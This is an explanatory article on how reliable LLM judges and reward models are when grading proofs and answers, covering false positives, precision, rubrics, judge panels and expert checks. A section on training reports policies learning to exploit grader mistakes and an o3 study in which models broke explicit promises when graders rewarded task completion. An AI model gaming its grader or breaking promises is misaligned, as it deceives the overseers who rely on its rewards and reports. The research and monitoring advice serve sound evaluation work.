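However, some of these false positives may be mistakes in the labels. Six judges from two model families all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, even though the correct option was in the prompt. Judges making separate mistakes would be unlikely to agree so closely, so it seems more likely that the labeling program misread many of the answers. The program marks any answer it can't extract as wrong, so rightly accepting such an answer counts as a false positive.

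A judge can also err towards rejection. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of the correct ones, and wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, or 3% of the wrong ones. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A developer therefore needs to measure both kinds of error on the intended task.

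A judge may also grade answers as if the question were sound, even when it isn't. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes some false statements. Some models "proved" one of them by treating the polynomials in two variables as a principal ideal domain, in which a single element generates each ideal. This is wrong because the ideal of polynomials with no constant term needs two generators, such as $x$ and $y$. Nearly every frontier judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. On another false statement, some models correctly gave a counterexample, but judges deducted marks because the models hadn't followed the instruction to prove the statement.

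### When correct proofs are rare

Suppose a developer uses a grader to find the correct proofs in a collection of 1,000, of which only 50 are correct. The grader accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 7 in 48 of the wrong ones, GPT-5's rate on the olympiad problems. It accepts 45 correct proofs and about 139 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the accepted proofs are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the proofs is correct, and the grader accepts a share $s$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, called the *precision*, is

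$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Keeping the same grader and changing only the share of correct proofs gives:

| Proofs that are correct | Grader's accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% | 86% |
| 20% | 86% | 61% |
| 5% | 86% | 25% |
| 1% | 85% | 6% |

The accuracy hardly changes, but the precision falls sharply. A benchmark that reports only accuracy, or uses equal numbers of correct and wrong proofs, can therefore make a grader look much more useful than it would be on a problem the policy rarely solves.

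To reach 90% precision when only 5% of proofs are correct, this grader would have to accept no more than about one in 190 wrong proofs. Showing that it does so would take a lot of expert marking. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was that low, a developer would need to see the grader reject about 570 wrong proofs without accepting any, and GPT-5's test included only 48 wrong proofs.

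### Grading against a known answer

Graders are far more reliable when they only have to compare a final answer with the correct one. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5 to mark answers to maths questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. The prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 only had to decide whether the tested model's final answer was equivalent to it, as 1/2 is to 0.5.

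Park and colleagues checked these verdicts with simple rules on the questions with whole-number answers. The rules extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses and matched GPT-5's verdict on 99.31% of those. Most of the 483 mismatches seem to be errors by the rules, because in 463 of them the rules had picked the final answer by a rough method, such as taking a number from the last line. Among the 44,982 responses where the answer was clearly marked or stood alone, only 20 verdicts differed.

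GPT-5 was an excellent grader on the Korean exam but untrustworthy on olympiad proofs. On the exam, it only had to compare two final answers and could ignore the reasoning. The check also didn't cover fractions and algebraic expressions, which are harder to compare.

Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen3 judge shows the same contrast. On problems with whole-number answers, adding the correct answer to the proof-grading prompt reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted from about 44% to 7%. On proofs, adding a marking scheme raised precision only from 23% to 24%. The judge still has to follow a proof's argument, because a wrong proof can closely resemble the reference proof and a correct one can use a completely different method.

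### Training on the grades

If a grader's verdicts are used as rewards, the policy learns to write more of whatever passes. In the example of 1,000 proofs above, suppose training makes all the accepted kinds of proof more common, in the same proportions, until the grader accepts every proof the policy writes. The pass rate rises from 18% to 100%, but the share of correct proofs rises only from 5% to 25%. That share could end up lower if wrong proofs that pass are easier to learn than correct ones, or higher if practice on the correct ones improves the policy's mathematics in general.

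Some training algorithms magnify false positives on the hardest problems. Take the method that trained RM-R1, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight proofs, all wrong, and the grader accepts one by mistake. With rewards of 1 and 0, the accepted proof gets

$$A = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

If half of the eight had passed, each accepted proof would get only 1. A lone false positive is therefore reinforced more strongly than a correct proof of an easier problem. Such cases needn't be rare, because if the grader independently accepts 7 in 48 wrong proofs, about 72% of batches of eight wrong proofs would include at least one that passes.

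Pan and colleagues note that the policy's answers also drift away from the reward model's training data. A false-positive rate measured before policy training may therefore underestimate the rate at the end of it.

A policy may learn to seek the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what graders reward. A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

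### Choosing a grader

| Grader | What it can check | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based verifier | Final numbers; programs with tests | Unusual formats; bad reasoning with the right result |
| Formal proof checker | Every step of a proof in a formal language | Anything that is hard to translate into that language |
| Judge with a reference answer | Whether two final results match | The reasoning; problems with no known answer |
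| Judge with a rubric | Separate requirements, including open-ended ones | Inconsistent verdicts; faults that the rubric leaves out |
| Several judges | Mistakes that the judges don't share | Mistakes that they do share |
| Human experts | Nearly any kind of answer | Cost, speed and occasional errors |

Rule-based verifiers take little compute, and a persuasive style doesn't affect them. Their errors usually come from extracting the answer incorrectly. Park and colleagues' rules found no final answer in about a quarter of the responses, so a developer who counted those as wrong would penalize a policy for its formatting. A judge that compares answers can handle most of these cases. When tests are used to grade code, a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input they don't cover.

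A formal proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. It would reject the false claim about polynomials that the judges in *QEDBENCH* accepted. But someone has to translate the problem into the formal language, and the checker can't check whether the translation is faithful. It would confirm that 80 × 0.75 + 80 × 0.1 = 68, for example, because the arithmetic is correct, even though this is the wrong calculation for the discounted coat. Translation errors are less of a problem for a well-known theorem, because experts can check one formal statement carefully and then use it to grade any number of proofs. The policy must also write its proofs in the formal language, or another model has to translate them, which makes the method poorly suited to grading a student's homework.

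Rubrics break a judgement into separate criteria. A rubric for a medical answer might award points for asking about allergies and deduct them for recommending an unsafe dose. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total. The judge no longer has to decide how much each criterion matters, but it can still misjudge whether the answer meets one, as it did with the students' exam answers.

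It may also give a different verdict each time it reads the same answer. *RAR²* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics in medicine, law, finance and other professional fields, finds that criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on a medical benchmark. The proposed remedy is to judge each answer several times and drop the criteria on which the verdicts vary too much. If repeated verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of $\phi$, the share of the variation in an average of $K$ verdicts that reflects real differences between answers is

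$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.2$, this share is 20% for a single verdict and 56% for an average of five. The method keeps a criterion if the share is likely enough to be at least half, or if there is too little evidence to decide. It raised the average test score by about 3 points for a small policy and nearly 4 for a larger one, compared with using every criterion. A language model also graded these tests, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to that kind of judge.

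Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, though. When the judge in *RAR²* always chose its most likely next token, its verdicts became more stable, but their agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

Another option is to combine several judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models a reference proof and a marking scheme for each of 1,000 olympiad proofs. Requiring all three to accept a proof gave the highest precision, 85.5%. A majority vote accepted the largest share of the correct proofs, 91.2%. A developer can therefore choose a rule according to whether accepting a wrong proof or rejecting a correct one is worse. But precision again depends on how many of the proofs are correct. If half of the 1,000 proofs were correct, the unanimous panel's precision would fall to about 24% on a collection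 where only 5% were correct.

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the best panel of three scored only 0.06 points higher than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly failed on the same answers. Having judges debate lowered accuracy, since a judge with the right verdict sometimes switched to match two that were wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that averaging different judges generally didn't beat the best one. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, collects four verdicts from one inexpensive model and accepts a proof if at least three are positive. This reduces random variation, but the model is likely to repeat some mistakes in all four verdicts, even with the true proof in the prompt.

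Whether a cheap judge is good enough also depends on its purpose. On 200 of the olympiad proofs, Grayzel found that two of the three inexpensive models, one of them GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with human graders about as well as frontier models did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried GPT-OSS-120B and two other models as judges for its benchmark, but rejected all three because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs. Such a bias might not lower overall agreement much, but it would make a benchmark unreliable for comparing those models.

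All these comparisons use human experts as the standard, but experts also make mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus are about 90% accurate. GPT-OSS-120B matched those labels 88% of the time, so the corpus can't show whether a stronger judge is more accurate than its human labellers. Having two experts grade each proof independently helps, but roughly doubles the cost. *TCS-BENCH* uses an automated grader because expert checking would be too slow and expensive.

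### Where no mechanical check exists

A program that can check the answers that matter is usually a better grader than a reward model. But no such program can decide whether a medical explanation is safe and clear or whether a legal memo considers the right objections, nor can one check most proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The realistic options are then a reward model, a judge model or a person, and people can't grade the thousands or millions of answers in a training run.

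A fallible grader can still be very useful if human experts check the proofs it accepts. In the collection of 1,000 proofs, it would accept about 184, and the experts would find 45 of the 50 correct proofs among them. They would read 82% fewer proofs but miss five correct ones. A stricter pass mark would reduce their reading further and reject more correct proofs. Losing some correct proofs in exchange for less reading could be excellent for a mathematician looking for one valid proof, but unacceptable for a school, where each false rejection affects a student.

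Reward models can also help by choosing between answers, without needing a pass mark. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write 256 proofs for another 2025 olympiad problem, at the limit of the model's ability. The same model compared the proofs in a knockout tournament until 16 remained, then graded each remaining proof 32 times, and the proof with the highest average grade won. The winner was correct in half the attempts, while a simpler tournament never selected a correct proof. This was a preliminary test on one problem, and someone still had to check whether the winning proof was right.

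During training, a developer can have experts regularly grade a random sample of the policy's latest answers, including ones the grader rejected. If the grader's pass rate rises from 40% to 70% while the experts' stays near 40%, the policy is learning to exploit the grader's mistakes. A sample of 100 answers is enough to reveal a gap that large, because the margin of error on the experts' pass rate is then about 10 points.
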